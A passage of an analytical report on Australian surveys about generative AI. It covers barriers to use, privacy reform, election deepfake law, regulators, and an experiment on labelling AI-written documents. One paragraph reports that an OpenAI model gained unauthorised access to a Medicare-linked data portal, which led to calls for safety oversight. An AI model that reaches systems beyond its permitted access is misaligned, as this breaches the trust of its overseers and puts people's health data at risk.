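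Roy Morgan's 65% is eight points higher than the figure in its *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems than it solves* (2023). The earlier sample had 1,481 people, so the size of the rise is uncertain by at least three points either way. Although the exact level of negative views is uncertain, the rise is too large to be chance.

### What people said limited their use

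ANU gave respondents a list of eleven possible limits and asked whether they agreed that each one "limits your use of Generative AI". It told them to answer even if they didn't use generative AI. Seven of the items went to everyone, three only to people with jobs and one only to students.

| Limit | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns about use of personal data | Everyone | 65.8% | 11.6% |
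| Lack of training or skills | Everyone | 57.0% | 14.4% |
| Frequent use will weaken my critical thinking | Everyone | 53.8% | 19.0% |
| Rules at my educational institution | Students | 51.2% | 15.7% |
| Frequent use will weaken my writing | Everyone | 48.7% | 22.3% |
| Frequent use will weaken my grasp of long or complex texts | Everyone | 48.7% | 21.8% |
| It might signal to future employers that they don't need my skills | Employed | 39.9% | 32.1% |
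| It might signal to my employer that my job isn't necessary | Employed | 36.6% | 33.3% |
| Workplace guidelines or policy | Employed | 35.8% | 26.3% |
| It reduces my joy in performing tasks | Everyone | 34.6% | 27.4% |
| Connectivity issues | Everyone | 32.6% | 28.3% |

The ranking of the items is more reliable than the percentages. Every item asked people whether they agreed that something limited their use. Roy Morgan gave half its sample the opposite statement, but ANU didn't. Almost a third of respondents agreed that connectivity limited their use, although all of them belonged to an online panel. Some no doubt have slow or patchy connections, but others probably agreed out of habit.

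The item about workplace rules looks doubtful for a similar reason. Only 34% of workers in the Safe AI Campaign's survey said their workplace had guidelines on AI, slightly less than the share of workers in the ANU survey who felt limited by such guidelines.

Women and older people were the most likely to cite concerns about personal data and a lack of training. Employed people were less likely to cite either, perhaps because some had learned to use AI at work. Women were also slightly more concerned about their critical thinking (56.1%, compared with 51.4% of men), and no other trait made a significant difference to this concern. Men and women were equally likely to have used generative AI, so these concerns didn't stop women from trying it. They may have affected how often women used it or what they typed into it, but Herrington and colleagues don't report that.

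The list also leaves out having no need for a chatbot, which may be the most ordinary reason for not using one. Inaccurate output is missing too. It was the most common reason people gave Roy Morgan for saying that AI created problems for them personally (22%).

### Personal data

Most people say they are concerned about privacy when a survey lists it as a risk of AI, but few mention it without prompting. Privacy and surveillance ranked fifth, at 10%, among the reasons Roy Morgan's respondents gave for saying AI created problems for them personally. In the Safe AI Campaign's survey, 15% named data privacy or surveillance as the biggest risk of AI, but about 80% said they were concerned about it when they saw it on a list.

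Some people use generative AI despite concerns about data. ANU found that 48.6% of adults had used it and that 65.8% felt limited by data concerns. These shares add up to 114.4%, so at least 14.4% of adults, or about three in ten users, were in both groups. They might, for example, ask a chatbot about a rash without giving their name.

People outside ANU's panel share the worry. The OAIC, the federal privacy regulator, surveyed 1,504 people in March 2026 for its *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey* (2026). Of these, 69% considered AI a privacy risk and only 4% trusted AI companies. 93% thought it was not fair and reasonable for an organisation to train AI on personal information it had collected to provide a service.

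Chatbot makers handle conversations differently depending on the product, account type and settings. Users can look this up in the privacy policy, but 69% of the regulator's respondents said they always or often agreed to such policies without reading most or all of them. 78% felt they had little or no control over how organisations collect and use their information. Many people who worry about their data therefore probably don't know what happens to it.

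In 2024, Parliament amended the Privacy Act 1988, Australia's main law on how organisations handle personal information. According to Wotton Kearney's *Australian Privacy Act Reforms* (2026), the changes allow people to sue over serious invasions of privacy and require organisations to be open about automated decisions that significantly affect people's rights. OAIC notes that from December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies that they use AI or other automated systems to make such decisions. This will help people whose bank uses AI to assess loans more than people who want to know what happens to their chatbot conversations.

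A draft bill released on 31 August 2026 addresses chatbot users' worries more closely. It would require companies to meet a "fair and reasonable" test when they collect or use personal information. *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), from the Attorney-General's portfolio, explains that this would stop companies from using data for purposes Australians would never expect. Corrs' *Australia's Privacy Act reforms* (2026) lists stronger consent standards, limits on trading personal data and a right to have large digital platforms erase it.

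The regulator used the same words, "fair and reasonable", when it surveyed the public about training AI, but a court wouldn't have to agree with the public. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the bill leaves the exemptions for small businesses and employee records unchanged. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026) invited comments until 18 September and described the bill as subject to further consideration, so none of these protections applied when ANU ran its survey.

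### Training and skills

More than half of ANU's respondents said a lack of training or skills limited their use, and other evidence supports this. In the University of Melbourne study by Gillespie and colleagues, over 60% of Australians said they knew little about AI, according to Melbourne Business School. Stockhead's *Australians less trusting of AI than most countries* reports that only 24% had received any AI training or education, compared with 39% across all the countries in the study.

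These figures don't show that training increases use, because people who already use AI at work are more likely to take a course on it, and their employers are more likely to pay for one. People also don't need training to start using AI. Half of Australians in the same study used it regularly, so even if everyone with training was a regular user, at least half of the regular users had no training.

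In ANU's results, graduates were almost three times as likely as early school leavers to have used generative AI, but people at all education levels were equally likely to agree that a lack of training limits use. If missing skills were the main barrier, early school leavers should have agreed more often. Perhaps graduates meant that they couldn't get a chatbot to analyse a spreadsheet, while some early school leavers didn't feel limited because they had no wish to use one.

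Training may affect how well people use AI more than whether they use it. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index covers people's self-reported ability to check that information is trustworthy and to manage the personal data they share online. Older people and people with disability score particularly low on these skills. People who can't tell what data a chatbot will keep have good reason to avoid it, so training in these skills might also ease some of the worry about data.

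### Critical thinking

The third most common limit in ANU's survey was "My critical-thinking skills will depreciate with frequent use". This is a prediction, so a person could agree with it and still use a chatbot every day. In Roy Morgan's survey, loss of critical thinking and creativity was the most common reason respondents gave for saying that AI creates more problems overall, at 20%.

Herrington and colleagues cite *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues in which knowledge workers reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI. These are self-reports, like ANU's figures on saved time, and they don't show that the workers lost any ability. A manager who has a chatbot summarise a report puts less effort into that report, but may be just as capable of summarising the next one unaided. To measure a loss of ability,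 researchers would have to test people without AI after they had used it for a long time.

The studies of students in Turkey and the United States come closer to that kind of test. They support the worry about students who let a chatbot do their work more than the worry about those who ask it to explain things. They are much weaker evidence about adults who can already write a report or judge an argument, because the researchers measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

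### Exclusion or refusal

People who don't use generative AI may be held back by a lack of skills, confidence or access, or they may have decided that they don't want it. A free course at the local library might help the first group but would not help the second.

ANU's announcement favours exclusion as an explanation for why people don't use generative AI, describing concerns about personal data and a lack of training as barriers. The report recommends investment in skills and digital inclusion. AAP's *Aussies want AI restrictions, though most don't use it* reports that most Australians in the media literacy survey by Notley and colleagues wanted more training to become comfortable with the technology. Use is lowest among older people and those with little schooling, who tend to have the weakest digital skills.

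But many non-users seem to have decided against using generative AI. Most of those in ANU's survey didn't expect to start within a year, and many of those in the media literacy survey had no interest in it. Australia also ranked last among the countries in the Melbourne study for interest in learning more about AI, with 49% of Australians reporting moderate or high interest. Training wouldn't remove some objections, such as those about AI's use of energy and water, which made up 18% of the reasons people gave Roy Morgan for saying that AI creates more problems than it solves.

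About 33% of adults didn't use generative AI and had ruled out starting in the next year, while 57.0% of all adults said a lack of training limited their use. ANU's published figures don't show how many people belong to both groups, which could be anything from nobody to the entire 33%. Herrington and colleagues could settle this by publishing the answers about limits separately for users, non-users who expect to start and non-users who don't. Until then, training looks more likely to help people who already use the technology or are curious about it than to persuade those who have ruled it out.

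In a Tech Policy Design Institute survey of more than 2,300 people, 70% said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*). The institute's *Earning trust* divides Australians into four groups. The largest, at 45%, is open to AI but waiting for clear safeguards. Only 15% are "entrenched sceptics", which suggests that outright refusal is fairly rare.

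People who tell a pollster they would use AI more if it were safer may not do so. New rules could also affect behaviour only if people heard about them, and in the Melbourne study, 90% of Australians were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in Australia.

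## Who should govern generative AI, and its use in elections

Two-thirds of Australians in the ANU survey said it was the government's responsibility to govern the use of generative AI. More than three-quarters wanted penalties for using deepfakes in election campaigns. Deepfakes show people saying or doing things they never did. At the time, the federal government relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance. In November 2026 it announced a regulator for the companies that build the most powerful AI, but had not yet legislated for it. There was also no federal law against election deepfakes, although two states had passed their own.

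### Who should be responsible

ANU asked respondents whether each of six parties should be responsible for governing the use of generative AI. Respondents could agree for as many parties as they liked. Herrington and colleagues report the answers.

| Who should be responsible | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 66.2% | 22.9% | 10.9% |
| Individual organisations | 61.0% | 26.8% | 12.2% |
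| Individual users | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Technology developers | 49.1% | 27.8% | 23.2% |
| Technology providers | 49.0% | 28.0% | 23.1% |
| An independent authority | 48.1% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

The percentages who agreed with each of the six statements add up to 332.5%, so respondents agreed with more than three on average. They could do so consistently because the statements gave the parties different responsibilities. Organisations would govern "their use" of generative AI and individuals "their own use", while the government would govern use in general. For example, someone could want the government to make the rules, a hospital to decide whether its doctors may use a chatbot to write patient notes, and each doctor to check those notes.

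People answer differently when they have to pick one party. The Safe AI Campaign, which wants stronger AI rules, asked in January 2026 who should be "most responsible" for managing the risks of AI. Government came first (38%), followed by technology companies and AI providers (27%), the public and users (12%), and international bodies (9%). Most people who hold users responsible evidently don't think users should be the most responsible. Companies ranked higher than in the ANU survey, perhaps because the question was about managing risks, and the company that built a model is best placed to fix it.

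### Support for an independent authority

In ANU's press release, Biddle said that almost half of Australians believed an independent authority should govern the use of generative AI. Just before this quotation, the release gave the higher figure for government. A reader who saw only the quotation could think an independent authority was a popular choice, although it had the lowest agreement of the six.

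The independent authority's last place means little, because it was only about one point behind developers and providers, too small a gap to rank the three reliably. It also had fewer opponents than either. Among people who took a side, 74% favoured an independent authority, compared with 68% for developers and 86% for government.

The independent authority stood out for the 35.4% of respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed. The statement, "It should be an independent authority that is responsible", didn't specify who would appoint the authority, what it could do or whom it would be independent of. One respondent might have pictured a government regulator that could issue fines, and another a panel of experts set up by the industry. The wording may also have put off people who wanted the authority to share the work with government. The survey found little resistance to an independent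 regulator, but given this ambiguity, it doesn't show that most Australians were asking for one.

### Whom people trusted

ANU also asked how far people trusted eight institutions to develop or manage generative AI responsibly.

| Institution | Trust somewhat or completely | Don't trust at all |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 68.4% | 8.6% |
| Australian government | 55.8% | 15.7% |
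| International organisations | 54.2% | 16.0% |
| European Union | 50.6% | 15.8% |
| Independent developers and open-source communities | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Technology companies | 43.3% | 14.8% |
| American government | 24.8% | 39.1% |
| Chinese government | 17.4% | 48.5% |

Universities came first, almost 13 points ahead of the Australian government, but their lead could be partly due to a university having run the survey. Respondents who knew this may have favoured universities out of politeness, and people who distrust academics may be less willing to answer their questions. The lead could also be partly due to universities having an easier role, since they neither make the rules nor sell the best-known chatbots.

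The low ranking of technology companies is easier to believe, especially because the survey was made in partnership with one. In the Safe AI Campaign's survey, 62% thought technology companies were more likely to be "pursuing profits at any cost", and 28% thought they were probably working hard on ethics and guardrails. Both descriptions are extreme, so many people must have chosen whichever was closer to their view.

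Trust in the Australian government depended heavily on how people voted in the 2025 federal election, which the Labor Party won. It was 74.2% among Labor voters, 58.3% among Greens voters, 44.6% among Liberal voters and 35.3% among people who voted for anyone else. A third of that last group didn't trust the government at all. Many respondents probably had Anthony Albanese's Labor ministers in mind rather than the public service, so a change of government could shift these figures even if AI policy stayed the same.

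Trust was also higher among people under 35, graduates and people in capital cities. Herrington and colleagues found that these patterns remained when they accounted for how people had voted.

More people said the government should be responsible for generative AI (66.2%) than trusted it to manage the technology responsibly (55.8%). So at least one adult in ten wanted the government to govern AI but had little or no trust in it to do this well. These people might prefer a regulator that ministers can't direct, but ANU hasn't published figures that would show whether they do.

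### From voluntary guidance to a planned regulator

The federal government planned binding rules for high-risk AI but dropped them in 2025. New Kerala reports that the ten rules would have included risk-management plans and a way for people to challenge automated decisions. According to Region (2026), a Canberra news site, the government also spent almost $200,000 looking for experts to sit on an AI advisory body, then scrapped the body a few months after announcing it.

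On 25 November 2025, five weeks after ANU's fieldwork ended, the government announced an AI Safety Institute. Information Age reported that its tasks include monitoring risks, making sure AI companies comply with Australian law and advising on changes to that law. The Minister for Industry and Innovation (2025), Tim Ayres, argued that Australia needed to be able to assess the risks as the technology changed. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, welcomed the plan in a statement from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). But the institute is part of the industry department, so it is not an independent authority like the one ANU asked about.

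The National AI Plan followed in December. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes it as favouring voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing laws over one comprehensive law. In a passage Region quotes, the government argued that regulation had to recognise how fast technology was changing. That is a reasonable argument against writing detailed rules for today's chatbots, but a weaker one against requiring companies to report serious incidents, since that duty doesn't depend on how a particular model works.

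Two months after these announcements, only 9% of adults in the Safe AI Campaign's survey had heard of the institute or the plan. After reading a one-sentence description of each, 57% expected the institute to be effective and 54% expected the same of the plan. The descriptions listed only good intentions, so these results show goodwill rather than a judgement of the policies.

Support for strict rules in that survey had risen to 36%, from 28% in August 2025. A balanced approach was still the most popular choice, but its share had fallen from 61% to 53%. The campaign takes this as a sign that the public may be losing patience. The increase is too large to be chance, but it can't be mainly a reaction to the National AI Plan, because so few people had heard of the plan.

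The government changed course on 15 July 2026, when Albanese promised "clear, consistent and mandatory" national AI standards in a speech at the University of Sydney (University of Sydney, 2026). The Prime Minister's accompanying media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, gives early 2027 as the expected date for legislation and presents the standards as a way to attract investment on Australia's terms while protecting energy bills, water supplies and artists. Large data centres would have to pay for their own new power supply, and no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control.

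The public was more worried about other risks. When the Safe AI Campaign asked people to name the biggest risk of AI in their own words, 22% mentioned jobs, 15% misinformation and deepfakes, and 15% privacy. Only 2% mentioned environmental costs, and 1% creativity and intellectual property. As with privacy, far more people were concerned when they saw these risks on a list (69% about AI's use of energy and water, and 72% about copyright).

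A list of consumer safety priorities on 20 July came closer to the public's main worries. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, it includes stronger privacy law, safer use of AI at work, rules for automated decisions by federal agencies and a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies responsible for preventing harm. Wing Kuang reported for SBS News that the shift towards tougher regulation was broadly welcome, but that the government faced pressure to give more detail and act more decisively on risks.

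Other critics questioned the economic case. The new Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet is meant to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the department's *Office of AI*. Stephen King of the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, told a parliamentary committee in October that the benefit of hosting the most advanced models was "an open question". King also suggested giving artists and AI companies three years to strike their own deals before changing copyright law, according to The Queenslander's report on the hearing, *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026).

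A security breach then pushed the government towards regulating AI developers. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the incident became public only in September. The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

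On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for "frontier" AI companies, those that develop the most capable models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists three main duties. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government. The regulator could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks and disclose their safety frameworks.

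The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that ministers hope for benefits from AI but warn of risks and public distrust. Two-thirds of ANU's respondents wanted government to take responsibility, and the plan for mandatory safeguards fits that view. It might also satisfy those who wanted an independent authority, depending on how much control the legislation gives ministers. But ANU asked about governing the use of generative AI, while the planned regulator would oversee the companies that make it. Other laws would still have to deal with, for example, a real estate agent who advertises a house with misleading AI images.

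The committee's final report, released later that month, made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that these include a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, payment for creators whose work trains AI models, and earlier consultation with workers before employers introduce AI. The federal government still had to consider the recommendations, and none was law.

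### What people wanted in elections

ANU found that 79.4% of adults were concerned about generative AI in politics. This total combines the 44.3% of adults who answered "somewhat concerned" on the questionnaire with the 35.1% who were very concerned, though the press release describes the whole group as "concerned or very concerned". Concern rose from 72.8% among people under 35 to 86.8% among those aged 55 and over. It was lower among people who had used generative AI (74.6%) than among those who hadn't (83.9%).

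Misinformation was the main worry. Almost three-quarters of respondents (73.6%) agreed that generative AI poses a risk to democracy by spreading it, and 67.2% saw a risk that sensitive political data could leak. Fewer (44.5%) agreed that generative AI could help candidates with less money to compete.

The survey then offered ten statements about rules for election campaigns.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
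|---|---|---|
| Penalise false information online about candidates | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| Penalise the use of deepfakes | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| Penalise false information online about parties | 77.9% | 6.1% |
| Regulate the flooding of social media with AI content | 77.7% | 5.5% |
| Penalise false information online about policy outcomes | 77.5% | 6.0% |
| Require campaign material to state its source | 76.1% | 4.5% |
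| Require parties to report in detail on their use of AI | 75.3% | 5.2% |
| Ban the use of AI in election campaigns | 60.8% | 10.2% |
| The use of AI in campaigns is well regulated | 22.1% | 43.3% |
| No regulations are needed | 11.1% | 71.8% |

Only three of the seven most popular rules are specific to AI. The three on false information would also apply to lies written without AI, and the one on stating the source would also apply to ordinary leaflets, so much of this support is for honest campaigning in general.

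Among adults, 60.8% supported a ban on parties using AI, and 75.3% supported requiring parties to report their use of it. At least 36% must therefore have supported both, although the two rules seem to conflict because a party that obeyed the ban would have nothing to report.

Respondents judged each statement separately rather than putting together a consistent law. Someone who prefers a ban can still want parties to report their use of AI if Parliament doesn't pass one. Penalties for deepfakes are also compatible with a ban, because a ban needs penalties and people outside the parties can make deepfakes too.

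Many respondents may also have read "the use of AI" as meaning fake videos. Taken literally, the ban would stop a volunteer from correcting a leaflet's spelling with ChatGPT, or an independent candidate from translating it into Vietnamese. The ANU Law Reform and Social Justice Research Hub made this distinction in a submission to an Australian Capital Territory inquiry, proposing to ban deceptive deepfakes and require a prominent notice on other election material made with generative AI. A respondent who had that arrangement in mind could have agreed with both the ban and the narrower rules.

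Respondents' habit of agreeing with survey statements may have added a few points to each figure, but it can't explain the general pattern, because only 11.1% agreed that no regulations are needed.

### What election law allows

Federal law already covers one of the seven rules by requiring campaign material to carry an authorisation showing who is behind it. The Daily Aus' *The push to make it illegal to lie in political ads* explains that election advertisements can't mislead people about how to vote, but that parties face no penalty for misleading voters about other matters. The people who told ANU that AI in campaigns was well regulated were either satisfied with these limited rules or assumed that stronger ones existed. Among people under 35, 29.1% said it was well regulated, compared with 15.4% of those aged 55 and over.

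Jeff Pope, who heads the Australian Electoral Commission, described the limits of its powers to the parliamentary committee in October 2026. The Queenslander reports that the commission could act against a fake video of a senior politician telling voters to number their ballot papers wrongly, but not against one showing the prime minister handing a bag of cash to someone disreputable. Pope raised the possibility of compulsory labels on deepfakes, but warned that the more the commission has to judge what is true, the more people may question its impartiality.

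Pope also warned that a complete ban on deepfakes might breach the implied freedom of political communication. The High Court finds this freedom in the Constitution because voters need open political discussion to make a real choice. Parliament can restrict such discussion for a good reason, but the restriction must be proportionate to that reason. The ban on all AI that 60.8% of ANU's respondents supported would also prohibit harmless uses, so it is less likely to survive a challenge than a law against deceptive videos of real candidates.

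Federal politicians had debated the problem for two years by then. In the Parliament of Australia's *Interim report* of October 2024, a Senate committee recommended a review of possible rules, including a ban on political deepfakes during election periods. It wanted the government to respond with legislation before the election after next. Greens senator David Shoebridge called the recommendations "disappointing", according to InnovationAus' *Inquiry stops short of election ban on AI deepfakes*. The Greens wanted a temporary ban for the next election, with exemptions for satire and news reporting. Senators from the Coalition, the alliance of the Liberal and National parties, opposed any law meant to determine what is true in political advertising. On 1 April 2026, more than a year after the committee's final report, the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the inquiry.

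The government introduced a bill in November 2024 that would have banned deceptive deepfakes in federal elections. Brookes reports in *Govt's election deepfake ban to 'languish' until 2026* that the ban would have come too late for the 2025 election even if Parliament had passed it. In reply to another inquiry, the government also agreed that truth in political advertising laws would help voters trust what they were told. AAP reported that independent senator David Pocock called it "the height of hypocrisy" to agree without passing the legislation. Independent MP Zali Steggall introduced a new bill in June 2026, citing deepfakes as one of the reasons, according to The Point's *'Without these laws, our democracy is broken'* (2026).

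Some states moved faster. In March 2026 New South Wales (NSW) made it an offence to publish or distribute a deepfake during an election period. In *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, Roth and Gotsis (2026) call NSW the second Australian jurisdiction to legislate. South Australia also has a law on political deepfakes. Members of the NSW parliament disagreed about whether the new offences were compatible with the implied freedom of political communication.

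South Australia and the ACT also have general laws on truth in political advertising. But Region (2025) reports that the ACT's electoral commission said it could have done nothing if anyone had complained about AI in the territory's 2024 election. Ethan Zhu, a student researcher from the ANU group, told the ACT inquiry that banning generative AI from elections completely would be a mistake.

Political parties have made AI advertisements part of ordinary campaigning. The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026), an opinion article by Bill Browne, gives examples. In Victoria, the Liberals used a deepfake campaign to repeat rumours that the Labor premier naps during the workday, and Labor put its opponents in a Halloween-themed advertisement. In Tasmania, a Liberal minister posted an AI image of a sad child whose nativity play had supposedly been cancelled. The Point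 belongs to the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for truth in political advertising laws, and Browne chose the examples to support the case for such laws.

These cases also show that one rule won't do everything people told ANU they wanted. A ban on AI in campaigns would remove the Halloween advertisement, even though few viewers would mistake it for real footage. A law on deepfakes alone probably wouldn't cover the Tasmanian image, because it isn't a deepfake of anybody if the child doesn't exist. But the image could mislead people about a real school, so a law on false claims might apply to the post.

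NSW is likely to vote in 2027 with only the deepfake law in place. A petition for a general ban on misleading political advertisements gathered more than 31,500 signatures and led to a debate in state parliament in November 2026. The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026) reports that neither the Labor government nor the Coalition opposition committed to a ban.

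## An experiment on documents written with AI

In an experiment within the ANU survey, 77.3% of respondents wanted a professional's document to carry a label if AI had partly written it, and 41.5% thought the professional wasn't doing the job properly. People were more accepting when AI had written less of the document and when they imagined knowing the author. Experiments in other countries show that readers usually trust someone less after learning that the person used AI, so the label most respondents wanted would probably reduce trust in the author.

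### What respondents read

Each respondent read one short invented case, or vignette, with details that Herrington and colleagues drew at random. For example, a respondent might have had to imagine reading a document by a lawyer they had never met, a named woman in her 50s or 60s, and then imagine that AI had generated about half of it.

| Detail | Options |
|---|---|
| Name | 40 names, half female and half male; a quarter signalled an Anglo-Celtic background and the rest a minority one |
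| Profession | Journalist, academic researcher, government official, medical doctor or lawyer |
| Age | 20s, 30s or 40s, 50s or 60s |
| Familiarity | Known for many years, or never met |
| Share generated by AI | A small proportion, some, about half or most |

The names came from a 2012 Australian study of discrimination in hiring. The vignette didn't specify the kind of document or whether the author had checked the AI's text. Respondents presumably filled in these details themselves, perhaps imagining a referral letter from the doctor and a news article from the journalist. Any effect of the author's profession may therefore be partly due to the kind of document respondents imagined.

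### Why 30 people per combination is enough

Even without the names, the details can combine in 120 ways (5 × 3 × 2 × 4), which leaves about 30 respondents for each combination. Comparing two groups of 30 would be almost useless, because the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

To measure the effect of how much of a document was written with AI, the researchers can compare everyone who read "most" with everyone who read "a small proportion", roughly 890 people in each group. Because the computer drew each detail separately, both groups read about the same mix of professions, ages and names. The respondents are also alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like their doctor. Any difference too large to be chance must therefore come from the words about the AI share.

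The margin of error for that comparison is about 4.6 points, or slightly more after weighting. For the familiarity comparison, which splits the sample in half, it is about 3.3 points. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) used even smaller groups in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, collecting five responses for each of 198 combinations.

The design is less suited to showing how the details interact. To test whether the AI share matters more for doctors than for journalists, the researchers would have to compare groups of about 180, and they report no such results.

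### Most wanted a label, and few objected to one

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is an acceptable use of generative AI | 29.3% | 35.6% | 35.1% |
| The document should carry a label saying generative AI produced it | 77.3% | 16.0% | 6.8% |
| This person is not doing their job properly | 41.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |
| Government should regulate this type of use | 61.4% | 26.9% | 11.7% |

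At least 42% of respondents wanted a label but did not object to what the author had done, since only 35.1% called the use unacceptable. Support for regulation is close to the two-thirds who wanted government to govern generative AI in general.

The percentages are averages over the cases the researchers chose to present. A quarter of respondents read that AI had generated most of the document, and another quarter that it had generated about half. If professionals mostly use AI for small parts of their documents, the 29.3% figure understates how many people would accept professionals' actual use of AI.

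Every vignette also involved AI. Some people may think any journalist they don't know does the job badly, so without a vignette in which the author wrote everything, we can't tell from the 41.5% how much of the criticism was due to AI.

### What changed people's judgements

Herrington and colleagues analysed the answers with an ordered probit model, which treats the options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" as steps on a scale and estimates how each detail moves answers up or down it. They report the direction of the effects but not their size.

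| Change in the vignette | Acceptable | Needs a label | Not doing the job | Needs regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI generated a smaller share | More agreement | Contradictory reports | Less agreement | No clear effect |
| Known author instead of a stranger | More agreement | Slightly less agreement | Less agreement | No clear effect |
| Doctor or official instead of a journalist | No clear effect | No clear effect | Less agreement | More agreement |
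| Author's gender, ethnicity or age | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

People could have had a different reason for each answer, which might explain why the results for doctors and officials may look inconsistent. Writing is most of a journalist's job, while a doctor who gets help with a letter still has to treat patients. A mistake in a medical or official document can also do more harm, which is a reason to regulate it. ANU didn't ask people to explain their answers, so this is only a guess.

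ANU found no effect from names, which is mildly reassuring. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Penalizing Transparency?* that if some groups lose more than others by admitting to AI use, honesty is a greater burden for them. ANU found no sign of this, but could easily have missed a difference of two or three points. Some respondents may also have ignored the name, and prejudice against one minority could be hard to see if the researchers combined all the minority names.

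Some of the positive results could be flukes. If the researchers compared every option with a base case, they made 12 comparisons on each of four questions. Even if none of the details mattered, about two of those 48 comparisons would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

Researchers can guard against such flukes by registering their planned comparisons in advance. Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca (2025), in *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy*, registered a plan for a vignette experiment in the December 2025 ANUpoll, but Herrington and colleagues mention no such plan for October. The effects of AI share and familiarity are fairly reliable, because each appears on several questions and is plausible. The results for doctors and officials are less certain, because both depend on the same group of journalist vignettes.

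### Whether a smaller AI share makes a label less necessary

Herrington and colleagues write in their summary that people wanted a label less when AI had generated a smaller share of a document, but their detailed results contradict this. The appendix table that would settle the matter is missing, and ANU's repository entry for the report lists only a licence file for download.

The summary is more likely to be right. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 Americans vignettes about writing with AI and asked whether the writer needed to disclose it. Among people who imagined being the reader, the odds of saying yes were about 2.6 times as high when the writer had copied the AI's text with few changes as when the writer had used it only indirectly. The odds were about 3.5 times as high when the writer had let the AI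 take the lead. How much effort the writer had made didn't matter.

The wording of ANU's statement suggests the same. ANU asked whether the document should be labelled "as being produced by Generative AI", and that label would be misleading if AI had generated only a small proportion of the document.

The opposite result would be odd, because people would find a smaller share of AI writing more acceptable but also want a warning about it more. There is still a case for it, since readers are less likely to notice a few AI-written paragraphs in a human document and may need a label more.

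### Respondents' own traits

Women and older people were less likely to find the use of AI acceptable, more likely to want a label and far more likely to want regulation. People with a degree were less likely to want regulation. Where people lived, where they were born, what language they spoke at home and whether they had a job made no significant difference.

Herrington and colleagues write that they can be "reasonably confident in the causal direction" of these results, because views on a vignette can't change a person's age or sex. That rules out reverse causation, but not other explanations. For example, older people have used generative AI less, which could explain their disapproval. If so, today's 40-year-olds may not become less accepting as they age.

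The random draw ensures that older and younger people read similar vignettes, so older people's disapproval isn't due to having read worse cases. But age and education weren't randomly assigned, and graduates might have held the same views on regulation without a degree. The survey can therefore show that graduates were less keen on regulation, but not that going to university made them so.

### What a label does to trust

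In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report that admitting to AI use reduced trust in all 13 of their experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had reviewed its work.

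A later study by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, looked for the reason. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who learned that ChatGPT had drafted the letter trusted the director less and saw the director's work as less typical, less committed and less authentic. The experiment was small, but a repeat had similar results.

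Schilke and Reimann also interviewed people in writing about a manager who screened job applicants with ChatGPT. Several replied that she wasn't doing her job properly, and 41.5% of ANU's respondents gave a similar answer. The phrase fits people's objections, but they might not have chosen it themselves, because in both studies the researchers had put it in the question.

Schilke and Reimann tested reactions to people the participants barely knew, and ask whether the results would hold in established relationships. ANU's respondents were kinder to an author described as someone they had known for years, which suggests that familiarity helps. But people may be kinder to acquaintances whether or not AI is involved, and ANU didn't include a vignette without AI to check this.

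Other experiments have also mostly found that disclosing AI use lowers readers' opinion of the writing or its author. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, who valued creative writing less when they knew AI had produced or helped with it. Nakano and colleagues had 261 people in Japan rate an author before and after learning what percentage of the text AI had supposedly written. Their opinion of the author generally fell, most sharply for personal writing such as letters to friends. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

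AI wrote all of the texts in that study, so people changed their minds because of the disclosure, not the quality of the writing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) similarly found that readers couldn't recognise AI's involvement without a label.

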